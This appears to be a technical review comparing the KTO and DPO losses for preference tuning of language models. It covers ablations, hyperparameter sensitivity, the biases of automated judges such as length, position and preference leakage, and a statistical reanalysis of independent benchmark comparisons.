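Fixing the reference point at zero lowered scores by several points in mathematics and reasoning but hardly changed them on open-ended instructions. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that estimating the reference point is necessary when SFT used different data, as it did here, but estimating it made little difference, at least on AlpacaEval 2.

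Keeping only one answer per prompt, either the good one or the bad one, halved the data but also had little effect on the open-ended score. This result helps to rule out the explanation that KTO led DPO because it took more training steps. Splitting each pair gives KTO twice as many examples, so with a batch size of 32, a dataset of 32,000 pairs takes DPO 1,000 steps and KTO 2,000. *Humanline* (2025), a later paper that also compares the two methods, doubles KTO's batch size to equalize the steps. Ethayarajh and colleagues used a batch size of 32 throughout, so KTO probably made twice as many updates to the model. With one answer per prompt, however, KTO took the same number of steps as DPO and still scored 11.6.

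Giving KTO the logarithmic value curve that DPO uses caused the largest drop on AlpacaEval 2. This version still scored each answer separately against KTO's reference point, yet all six of its benchmark scores were within 2.5 points of DPO's. The shape of the value curve therefore seems to explain more of KTO's lead than the form of the data or the reference point does.

The noisy-feedback explanation only partly fits this finding. The version of KTO that replaces the usual curve with a straight line gives every answer the same weight, so it offers no protection from mislabelled answers, yet it won 10.3% of comparisons. The gap between it and standard KTO could be due to the choice of instructions. Perhaps DPO's curve does harm by giving extra weight to difficult examples, and giving them less weight than the others helps only a little.

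The straight-line version's reasoning score on BBH fell to 6.1. A straight-line loss has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by making bad answers ever less likely, even if this damages the model's other abilities. BBH accepts only exact matches, so some of the drop may have come from answers in the wrong format. Either way, the drop was barely reflected in the AlpacaEval 2 score, so a good score on open-ended instructions doesn't guarantee that a model is still reliable at other tasks.

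KTO can run without a reference model, which saves memory. This version compares an answer's log-probability with the average for the model's own answers, as if the reference model assigned every answer the same probability. It needed a weight of 1.75 on good answers, and weights of 1.5 or 2 lowered its mathematics and reasoning scores by several points. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared it with ORPO, which also uses no reference model. It scored higher than ORPO on AlpacaEval 2 (9.7 to 5.0) but lower on TydiQA (36.8 to 38.5).

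Jung and colleagues got different results with Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which also applies a logarithmic curve to separately labelled answers. They trained models of 1.6 and 7 billion parameters on Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback, and used GPT-4 as the judge. Without a reference point, their loss did worse than DPO. Adding one improved it considerably for both models on both datasets, and it beat DPO in two of the four cases. So DPO's curve can work well on separately labelled answers when combined with a reference point.

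The two sets of results may be compatible. BCO's reference point can fall below zero, unlike KTO's, and a logarithmic curve may need that flexibility. Testing this would require trying each curve with each kind of reference point, over several runs.

In the same experiments, KTO's improvement over the SFT model on Anthropic HH was only about half as large as DPO's. Jung and colleagues were promoting their own method, but their case for it didn't depend on whether KTO or DPO did better. KTO's advantage on UltraFeedback evidently doesn't carry over to every dataset.

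### Training with few good examples

KTO's practical appeal is that it doesn't need pairs or equal numbers of good and bad answers. To test this, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded a growing share of the good answers before training the 7-billion-parameter Llama, and kept all the bad ones. Discarding 90% of the good answers left ten bad answers for every good one, and most of the bad answers without a partner. KTO still beat a DPO model trained on the full data.

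Cutting the good answers by 90% removed 45% of the examples, because good answers had made up half the data. Each remaining good answer received a weight of 13.33 to make up for the imbalance, so the good answers together counted for about a third more than the bad ones.

Removing good answers at random creates a mild form of imbalance, because the remaining ones cover the same range of subjects as before. The test therefore doesn't include an imbalance between kinds of prompt, which weights can't correct.

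A second test trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset that often has several answers to the same prompt. People wrote these answers independently, so a version with only one answer per prompt resembles data that never came in pairs. Making this version removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's own.

| Training of Mistral 7B | Win rate | 90% confidence interval |
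|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.0% | 56.3–63.7% |
| KTO, all answers | 65.2% | 61.6–68.8% |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 63.1% | 59.5–66.7% |

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the smaller KTO run as outperforming DPO, but its 3.1-point lead is only about one standard error. Even the full KTO model's lead was significant only with human judges, not with GPT-4 as the judge. Still, KTO did about as well as DPO with little more than a quarter of the data, which is useful for a developer to know.

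Ethayarajh and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2 to test the Mistral models trained on OpenAssistant. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. KTO had a higher win rate than DPO and SFT at every temperature they tried.

### Learning rates and other settings

Ethayarajh and colleagues wanted a direct comparison with the original DPO experiments, so they trained every method with DPO's default learning rate unless they stated otherwise. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the model. But they found that it affects performance more than any other setting, and that KTO's best rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. For models of about 8 billion parameters, they recommend 0.000005 for KTO, ten times the DPO default.

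A lack of proper tuning probably held KTO back, so the experiments don't compare each method at its best. DPO's settings came from earlier work on other models and may not have suited these, particularly when training skipped SFT. The tests of KTO's parts have the same problem, since changing the value curve may require a different learning rate.

Ethayarajh and colleagues say a $\beta$ of 0.1 works well in most cases. They suggest 0.01 to 0.1 for a model that has already had SFT on the same data, and 0.1 to 0.5 for one that already performs very well. They recommend batches of 8 to 128 examples. Each microbatch needs at least two examples, or KTO can't estimate the reference point.

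Small changes to the weights could have large effects on KTO's scores. In the UltraFeedback run, raising the weight on good answers from 1 to 1.33 lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 45.4. Both weights are within the recommended range, yet the drop is nearly as large as KTO's lead over DPO on that benchmark. The same increase lowered the mathematics score only from 53.5 to 52.0. Lowering the weight to 0.5 cut the BBH score to 30.5.

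Later runs with the recommended learning rate show that the best recipe also depends on the goal. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, on UltraFeedback. They tested its open-ended answers on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length. It scored 16.6 with KTO alone and $\beta = 0.5$, and 13.0 with SFT first and $\beta = 0.1$. But on BBH, which tests reasoning, it scored only 20.4 with the first recipe and 32.4 with the second. These runs didn't include DPO.

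The largest model in any of these experiments had 30 billion parameters, and the tests of KTO's individual components used a single 7-billion-parameter model. The results are evidence about small open models from 2023 and 2024, and the advantage could shrink, grow or reverse in much more capable models.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when feedback is naturally a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, especially if one is much more common than the other. They consider the choice less clear when the data consists of preferences. They conclude that no single loss is best everywhere, because each rests on assumptions that suit some settings better than others. They also call for tests of the trained models in real use, which neither GPT-4's verdicts nor benchmark scores can replace.

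## Human and automated judges of open-ended answers

A win rate depends on the evaluation procedure as well as the model being tested. KTO's 12.5% and DPO's 7.8% in the UltraFeedback run came from AlpacaEval, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes. AlpacaEval's 805 instructions resemble those people typed into an online demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. For each instruction, the judge compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer from GPT-4 Turbo, shown in random order, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

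Win rates depend heavily on the baseline. The models in the UltraFeedback run won about one comparison in ten against GPT-4 Turbo. On OpenAssistant, where volunteers wrote the comparison answers, GPT-4 preferred Mistral 7B's answers 52.5% of the time even before Ethayarajh and colleagues trained it on feedback.

The judge's instructions also affect win rates. In the experiment with Pythia and Llama models, Ethayarajh and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. Including conciseness counts against models that ramble, as those trained with DPO but without SFT did. Win rates also vary by chance. The UltraFeedback models wrote their answers at a temperature of 0.7, so a second run would produce different answers and a slightly different win rate.

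In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), researchers rewrote benchmark prompts to suit particular kinds of user while mostly keeping the task the same. This often reversed which of two models the automated judges preferred. One reason may be that benchmark prompts suit a particular style of answer. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions and GPT-OSS-20B long, tutor-like explanations, and users differ in which they want.

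### Correcting for length

Automated judges tend to prefer longer answers. Dubois and colleagues measured this effect by asking the baseline model to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Its win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed.

Their correction estimates how much of each verdict is due to length, then removes that part. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on a model $m$ and the baseline $b$:

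$$P(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh(\Delta_x / s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta_x$ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others, with $\gamma_x$ estimated once from all the models on the leaderboard. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate:

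$$\text{win rate}_{\text{LC}} = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose $\phi$ is 0.6 and two models are equally good, so that the first and last terms are zero. If one model's answer is a standard deviation longer, the judge prefers it 61% of the time, compared with 50% without the length term. Another standard deviation of length raises the win rate only to 64%, because $\tanh$ levels off.

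With this correction, the baseline's scores in the concise and detailed tests moved much closer together, to 41.9% and 51.6%. AlpacaEval's ranking of models also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the statistical evidence for that improvement is modest (p = 0.07). Developers can still game the corrected score. Cutting most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, and keeping only the much better ones that were about as long as the baseline's, raised its score from 3.7 to 12.2.

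Correcting for length nearly closed the gap between two systems on the March 2024 leaderboard. One was trained with DPO and wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's on average, and the other was trained with KTO and wrote answers 23% longer. The correction lowered the DPO system's score from 34.9% to 30.0% and the KTO system's from 33.2% to 29.7%, which shrank the gap from 1.7 points to 0.3. This isn't a fair test of the two losses, because the DPO system also picked the best of 16 answers to each instruction.

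The correction for length treats any preference for longer answers as a mistake. When someone wants a thorough answer, the extra detail benefits them, but the corrected score leaves that benefit out.

Another approach is to make the answers the same length before judging them. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When four language models, including one of the summarisers, judged the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. The researchers then had the models rewrite each summary until it was close to a tenth of its article's length. The longer summary still won 57% of the time, although the average difference was now about one word. That difference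 is too small to notice, so some other quality that goes with length may explain the remaining preference.

### Order effects

Zarei and colleagues found that once length was controlled, the order of the summaries became the main problem. They showed each pair once in each order and required a choice. Depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt, the judge contradicted itself on between 24% and 53% of the pairs by choosing the same position both times, usually the one next to the article.

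Random ordering stops position bias from favouring one model, but the bias still shrinks real differences in win rate. If a judge goes by position on half the pairs and one method wins 70% of the rest on merit, that method's measured win rate is only 60%. Two closely matched methods such as DPO and KTO could therefore look more alike than they are. Zarei and colleagues reduced contradictory verdicts by 44–65% by letting the judge declare a tie and having it assess each criterion before deciding.

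Some model judges are much more sensitive than others to the order in which they see two answers. In *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping the order changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict on 142 pairs of summaries and Claude Haiku 4.5's on 908. In 794 of those 908 pairs, Claude Haiku chose whichever summary came second.

### Judges related to the training data

A judge may also favour a model that learned from a model related to the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained small models to imitate each set of answers, then used the three large models to judge the small ones.

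As judges, GPT-4o and Gemini each clearly favoured the student model trained on that judge's answers. With Mistral 7B as the student, the bias score was 23.6%. If the two judges' verdicts average out to a tie, each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins. When the judges were GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero. The bias was worst for the smallest students and for subjective questions, so it is a particular concern for small models writing open-ended answers.

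The UltraFeedback comparison of KTO and DPO has this weakness, because GPT-4 models produced both the training ratings and the final verdicts. Neither method started with an advantage, but KTO may have won by learning more of GPT-4's preferences, including ones that people don't share. The effect on UltraFeedback could be smaller than in Li and colleagues' main experiment, which trained models to imitate the judge's own answers. That ties a model more closely to the judge than learning from its ratings does.

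Some models rate their own answers lower than other judges do. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, and found biases from −38% to +90%. Self-preference also doesn't always change a ranking. Dubois and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges of five models and got the same order from each. Mistral Large ranked two of the other models above itself.

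### What people thought of KTO and DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues also had people judge answers from Mistral 7B models trained on OpenAssistant, a dataset labelled without GPT-4. The researchers drew 256 test prompts at random, each a conversation ending with a message from the user. Workers at an annotation company chose between the trained model's reply and the one in the dataset. They skipped questions that needed expertise, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons for each method.

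People preferred KTO's reply in 72.9% of cases and DPO's in 62.1%. GPT-4's figures for the same models were 65.2% and 60.0%. To see how much of this could be chance, we need the standard error of each win rate $p$, which for $n$ comparisons is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the human judges, the standard error is 3.0 points for KTO and 3.3 for DPO, so the standard error of the gap between them is $\sqrt{3.0^2 + 3.3^2}$, or about 4.5 points. For GPT-4, the published 90% intervals are ±3.6 and ±3.7 points, which correspond to standard errors of about 2.2 each and 3.1 for the gap.

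| Judge | KTO | DPO | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.9% | 62.1% | 10.8 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4 | 65.2% | 60.0% | 5.2 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Difference between the gaps | | | 5.6 | 5.5 | 1.0 |

A gap of 2.4 standard errors or more would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if the methods were equally good, so this is fair evidence that people preferred KTO's replies. The gap in GPT-4's judgments was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold for statistical significance of about 2.

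These results don't establish Ethayarajh and colleagues' claim that KTO's lead is larger with human judges than with automated ones, so their theorem about human value may have no difference to explain. The two leads differ by about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly a third of the time. If the percentages stayed the same, establishing the difference would take about four times as many comparisons from both kinds of judge.

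This calculation treats the samples as independent, although KTO and DPO answered the same prompts. Matching the verdicts prompt by prompt could give smaller errors. GPT-4's narrower intervals imply that it judged more than twice as many replies as people did, so the two kinds of judge didn't see the same set. Nobody compared KTO's replies directly with DPO's. The judges compared each method's replies with the dataset's, using one training run per method.

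On individual items, people and GPT-4 agreed 68.7% of the time for KTO and 65.9% for DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues take this as support for using GPT-4 as a judge, but much of the agreement could be due to chance. If people pick the KTO reply 72.9% of the time and GPT-4 picks it 65.2%, they would agree on 57% of items even if their choices were unrelated. Kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.27 for KTO and 0.28 for DPO, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

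Some of this disagreement probably reflects differences among people rather than between people and GPT-4, since the annotators in Bansal and colleagues' study also often disagreed with one another. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't report how often two workers agreed, so there is no human baseline for GPT-4's figures.

### Newer judges and creative writing

More recent automated judges can be very reliable on narrow questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an automated judge and people each judged whether a reply broke a specific written rule. The automated judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (88.9%).

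Automated judges agree with people much less often on questions of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, tests judges on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Trained annotators had scored the texts for creativity, and the researchers removed texts with errors and pairs with large differences in length. Fourteen language models picked the annotators' choice 53.9% of the time on average, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Standard reward models did so 52.7% of the time, though two of the four have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which may be a mistake in the table.

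One reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The paper attributes these results to the reasoning, but two similar models scored only 50–63%, and general-purpose models that reason first did no better than other general-purpose models.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 stories written by people and 100 written by language models, without revealing who wrote which. People rated the two groups about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The automated judge gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, whichever model had written it, so a judge like that couldn't separate a KTO model from a DPO model. The judge's scores for human stories varied, but they had almost no relation to people's ratings of how surprising the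 stories were.

Other creativity studies also find limited agreement. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.159 between human and automated scores. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), a panel of three language models agreed with one of the authors on 66% of judgements, and on 75% when the panel was unanimous. Keeping only unanimous verdicts could therefore make the panel more reliable, but it would discard about a third of the verdicts.

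A model judge can often mispredict which answer a user will choose, even when it has facts about that user. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.2, a much newer model than the GPT-4 that judged KTO, predicted which of two answers a user would choose. With stored facts about the user, it was right 58.1% of the time. In a version of the test that combined both orders of the answers, it chose the answer that used those facts in 67.2% of comparisons, while users chose it in only 45.0%.

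Automated judges sometimes agree closely with human raters. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) reports a close match between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings of Persian literary writing and the average of two human annotators. *RAVEL* (2026) checked a judge of long-form writing against 36 expert annotators. Giving the judge a high-quality reference text was the most useful part of its set-up, improving its agreement with the experts by 36% when models wrote whole texts. Developers therefore need to check a judge on the kind of writing they care about before relying on its win rates.

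### Why a win rate can't test utility

Even with a perfect judge, a win rate can't establish whether KTO delivers more utility, because it ignores the size of each win or loss. Suppose one method's answers beat the comparison answers by 1 point on a 10-point scale on 60% of prompts and lose by 1 point on the rest. Its win rate is 60% and its average gain is 0.2 points. Another method wins by 3 points on 40% of prompts and loses by 1 point on the rest. Its win rate is 40%, but its average gain is 0.6 points.

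The human evaluation tested KTO on something close to DPO's training objective, which is to produce the answers people choose. KTO did well, but that isn't evidence that maximising modelled utility gave people more actual utility.

In a simulation, researchers can measure utility directly. Whitfill and Slocum used a reward model in place of a person to assign a true value to every UltraFeedback answer. They trained one model with DPO on which answer had the higher value, and another with cardinal DPO on the size of the difference. The second model's answers had a 50% higher value on average. On held-out pairs, the two methods did about equally well when the difference in value was small, but cardinal DPO did better than DPO as the difference grew. The test favours cardinal DPO because that method's training data included the quantity the researchers measured.

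When real people judge answers, even a small change to the voting form can help. Users of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, can declare a tie or reject both answers. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed 128,317 of these votes and found that 17% were ties and 15% were "both bad". A forced choice would have recorded all of these as ordinary wins. The "both bad" votes are especially useful because they give a rough zero point, which choices between two answers otherwise lack.

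Fradkin and colleagues used the votes to estimate how much utility different users get from accuracy, length, tables and other features. They then simulated choosing the best of ten models' answers for each prompt and user. This beat always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user, 65% of the time, even though the chosen models had lower average benchmark scores. Choosing by prompt alone beat it 54% of the time. But they estimated utility from votes using a logistic formula much like Bradley-Terry, so the estimates measure how much people gain only if that formula is right.

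Ratings that people give after working with a model are more direct. In *Personality Matters* (2025), people used GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 for tasks such as data analysis and writing, then rated each model's helpfulness out of 5. One personality group gave Claude 4.4 and GPT-4 3.6, while another gave Claude 3.7 and GPT-4 4.3. With the two groups weighted equally, the averages are nearly the same, at 4.05 for Claude and 3.95 for GPT-4, even though each group strongly preferred a different model.

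Judging single replies can also miss problems that develop over a conversation. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), ratings of a language model's replies fell as the dialogue went on, while ratings of human-written replies held steady. Another language model produced the ratings in this part of the study, so they should be treated with the same caution as other automated judgments.

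People may also fail to notice some of what an answer does. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares ratings of emotional-support replies by ordinary people and by clinically trained experts. Kappa between the two groups was only 0.41 to 0.53 on how far the replies soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed the user's view. Two automated judges agreed more closely with the experts, with kappa of 0.63 to 0.72. For this kind of advice, agreement with ordinary users may be the wrong test of a judge, and a thumbs-up may not fully measure whether the reply helped.

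## Independent comparisons on chat benchmarks

Most comparisons of KTO and DPO by researchers who invented neither method come from papers that propose a third and use these two as baselines. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, trained four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with each method. One of their tests was MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations in which GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. The KTO models averaged 8.78 and the DPO models 9.05.

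Mistral 7B accounts for almost all of that gap, with KTO scoring 7.9 and DPO 8.9. The methods tied on Llama 3 8B (9.1) and Gemma 2 9B (9.2), and DPO led by 0.1 on Qwen2.5 7B. Without Mistral, the averages are 9.07 for KTO and 9.10 for DPO. If scores for single conversations have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 0.24, so only the Mistral difference is too large to be easily explained by chance.

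Methods that tie on MT-Bench can also differ widely on other benchmarks. On Llama 3, DPO and KTO both scored 9.1 on MT-Bench, but DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 46.8% and KTO's was 34.9%. MT-Bench has few questions, and GPT-4 marks each answer on its own, so good models all score close to 9. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, compare each answer with one from a GPT-4 model and separate the methods better.

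Sun and colleagues made their training data from UltraFeedback's prompts. The model being trained generated five answers to each prompt, and a reward model called ArmoRM picked the best and the worst. DPO used the resulting pairs, and KTO used the same answers individually, each labeled good or bad.

### A near repeat of the UltraFeedback run

This set-up comes from *SimPO* (Meng et al., 2024), which introduced a loss with no reference model and compared it with KTO, DPO and several other methods in four settings. Two settings started from models whose only post-training was SFT, and used UltraFeedback's own answers. The other two started from finished chat models, which wrote new answers for the reward model PairRM to rank.

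One of these settings nearly repeats the run in which KTO's inventors found a clear lead for KTO on open-ended answers. The two runs use similar Mistral 7B models after SFT, the same dataset and the same judge.

| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2, not corrected for length | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| DPO | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 9.1 |

The two teams' SFT models were almost equally good, but the ranking of KTO and DPO reversed. DPO's score differed by 4.7 points between the teams, as much as KTO's lead over DPO in the original run.

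The teams' training setups differed in several ways, any of which could be responsible. Meng and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and $\beta$ for each method, while KTO's inventors mostly used DPO's default learning rate. Meng and colleagues also used batches of 128 examples instead of 32, and trained every method with the Adam optimizer instead of RMSProp.

### Which gaps exceed sampling error

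The next table gives KTO's win rate, DPO's win rate, and DPO's lead in standard errors. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are not corrected for length because the published standard errors apply only to the uncorrected figures.

| Study | Model | Source of the labels | Tuning of each method | AlpacaEval 2 (judge: GPT-4 Turbo) | Arena-Hard (judge: GPT-4 Turbo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B after SFT | GPT-4 ratings | 4 learning rates, 3 values of $\beta$ | 9.1 vs 12.5 (2.5) | 5.6 vs 10.4 (6.3) |
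| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B after SFT | GPT-4 ratings | As above | 12.4 vs 15.5 (2.1) | 12.5 vs 15.9 (2.6) |
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | PairRM | As above | 23.6 vs 24.9 (0.7) | 17.9 vs 16.3 (−1.2) |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | PairRM | As above | 31.8 vs 37.9 (3.1) | 26.4 vs 32.6 (3.9) |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | ArmoRM | Not stated | 32.1 vs 47.5 (about 7) | 27.3 vs 35.2 (about 4) |
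| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | ArmoRM | 5 learning rates, 3 values of $\beta$ | 32.5 vs 42.7 (4.9) | 27.8 vs 32.7 (2.3) |
| Sun and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | ArmoRM | As above | 20.2 vs 20.2 (0) | 14.4 vs 17.1 (2.2) |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B Instruct | ArmoRM | As above | 54.5 vs 65.8 (5.6) | 51.8 vs 60.3 (4.5) |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | ArmoRM | As above | 30.5 vs 31.8 (0.7) | 46.6 vs 54.3 (3.4) |

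DPO leads by more than two standard errors in 14 of these 18 comparisons. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large in about one of the 18. KTO leads in one comparison, by 1.6 points, which is within sampling error. The standard errors for the two approximate figures come from Sun and colleagues' run on the same model, because Meng and colleagues published none for theirs.

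These standard errors cover only the choice of prompts, not differences between training runs or between teams' test set-ups, which we can also estimate from the table. Both teams trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own answers with ArmoRM's labels, but DPO's win rate was 47.5% in one study and 42.7% in the other. Before this training, the same model won 25.3% of comparisons in one study and 27.4% in the other. Sun and colleagues note that results depend on choices such as the version of the AlpacaEval software.

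A lead of three points on AlpacaEval 2 could therefore come from such differences. DPO's leads of 10 to 15 points on Llama 3 Instruct and 11 on Gemma 2 are too large to be explained this way. But the two studies aren't fully independent. Sun and colleagues reused most of Meng and colleagues' recipe, so if it puts KTO at a disadvantage, it does so in both studies.

The large MT-Bench gap on Mistral is much less well supported. When Meng and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B chat model on PairRM's labels, the KTO version scored 7.7 and the DPO version 7.6, with GPT-4 as the judge.

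### Emotional-support conversations

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results for a narrower kind of conversation. In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, they trained models to comfort people going through events such as a divorce. Before each reply, the model picks one of eight strategies, such as validating the person's emotions or planning next steps together.

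To make training data, they had language models extend 100 conversations in many directions and score each reply for empathy, information, how human it sounded and choice of strategy. Strategy counted seven times as much as each of the others. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B both by adjusting all the model's parameters and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

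Models trained with DPO chose strategies more accurately than those trained with KTO in four of the six cases. DPO's largest lead was on Qwen (28.8 to 25.6), and KTO's largest was on Gemma (39.7 to 35.6), both with full training. The KTO models were less prone to overuse particular strategies in five of the six cases.

Zhao and colleagues also used ROUGE-L to measure how closely each reply's wording matched a reference reply. KTO scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher than DPO on all three models with full training, but DPO scored 0.2 to 0.6 points higher on all three with LoRA. So the ranking depended on which parameters they trained. These scores are weak evidence about which method people would prefer, because a comforting reply can use entirely different words from the reference, and picking the expected strategy doesn't ensure that the reply comforts anyone.

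For summarization, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) includes both losses but mainly examines how they generalize to new domains.

### How much tuning KTO received

Meng et al. and Sun et al. searched the same hyperparameter ranges for KTO as for DPO, but those ranges suit DPO better. The highest learning rate either team tried was 0.000001, a fifth of the 0.000005 that KTO's inventors recommend for models of about this size.

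When Meng and colleagues tested their own loss on Llama 3 8B Instruct, raising the learning rate from 0.0000004 to 0.000001 increased the length-corrected win rate from 38.8% to 53.7%. That increase is about as large as DPO's biggest lead over KTO. If KTO responds similarly, a higher learning rate could close much of the gap on this model.

A higher learning rate may not help as much on Gemma 2, where Meng and colleagues' loss scored between 71.0% and 72.4% at three learning rates from 0.0000006 to 0.000001. Those rates span a narrow range, and KTO may behave differently, but the results don't suggest that a low learning rate explains KTO's poor performance on Gemma.

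KTO also has more settings to tune. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three: the weight on good answers, the weight on bad answers, and $\beta$. Both benchmark studies fixed the two weights at 1 and tried no $\beta$ above 0.1, although KTO's inventors suggest values up to 0.5 for strong models.

Zhao and colleagues searched a wider range of values and chose quite different ones. With full training, they used a $\beta$ of 0.9 for KTO on Llama and 0.5 on Gemma. In five of six cases, they gave bad answers only 0.3 to 0.6 times the weight of good ones. They also used large values of $\beta$ for DPO in some cases, so the narrow range may have hurt both methods. But they kept DPO's learning rate for KTO, so they didn't fully tune KTO either.

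The choice of sampling temperature also favoured DPO. For their Llama 3 model after SFT, Meng and colleagues tested five temperatures on a DPO-trained version and used the best one, 0.9, for every method. KTO might have done better at another temperature.

### What the labels contain

The benchmark data may also suit DPO. A reward model such as ArmoRM always gives the same answer the same score, so its choices can't contradict each other the way many people's choices can. The KTO paper predicted that DPO would do better on clean, consistent preferences, and these results fit that prediction.

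When Meng and colleagues replaced the reward model PairRM with the stronger ArmoRM to label the training data for Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO's length-corrected win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, while KTO's rose only from 33.1% to 34.1%. KTO may be less able to use fine distinctions between answers, or its learning rate may have been too low for it to learn much from either set of labels.

A fair test would add mistakes to the labels and check whether KTO catches up. Sun and colleagues reversed some of the choices in one experiment with Mistral 7B. The length-corrected win rate of Meng and colleagues' loss fell from 29.3% to 26.2% with 10% of choices reversed, and to 24.5% with 20% reversed. But the experiment included neither KTO nor DPO, so we can't tell from it whether KTO resists noise better.

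Splitting pairs can give KTO misleading labels here too, since the worst of a strong model's five answers to an easy question may still be good. It can also change how often a method trains on an answer. In Zhao and colleagues' data, one good reply can appear in several pairs, each with a different bad reply. DPO trains on the good reply once per pair. For KTO, Zhao and colleagues removed duplicates after splitting the pairs, so the good reply appeared only once. Giving bad replies a lower weight may partly make up for this.

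### Answer length, judges and interested authors

In Meng and colleagues' test of Mistral 7B after SFT, KTO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about 23% shorter than DPO's. Correcting for length reduced DPO's lead from 3.4 points to 2.0. Arena-Hard had no such correction, so some of DPO's larger lead there may come from longer answers.

In Sun and colleagues' test of Mistral 7B Instruct, the length correction had the opposite effect. DPO and KTO tied at 20.2% before the correction, but DPO led by 22.5% to 18.9% after it, which suggests that KTO's answers were longer. KTO's corrected score was also below the 21.3% the model scored before either method was applied. Meng and colleagues found that no method consistently produced longer or shorter answers, so length doesn't explain DPO's advantage across all the models.

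Changing the judge can also alter the results. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes a large discrepancy with Meng and colleagues' results to its use of GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on Arena-Hard. Scores from the two papers therefore shouldn't be ranked together.

Authors who propose a new method want it to beat the baselines, and they usually know best how to tune their own method. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its new method, EXPO, beats KTO on Anthropic HH. The paper also criticises KTO for holding parts of its loss fixed when calculating each update, which could in principle keep it from reaching the best solution. Afanasyev and Iov, whose own loss has eight settings, used a single $\beta$ of 0.1 for DPO and ran their experiments with one random seed.

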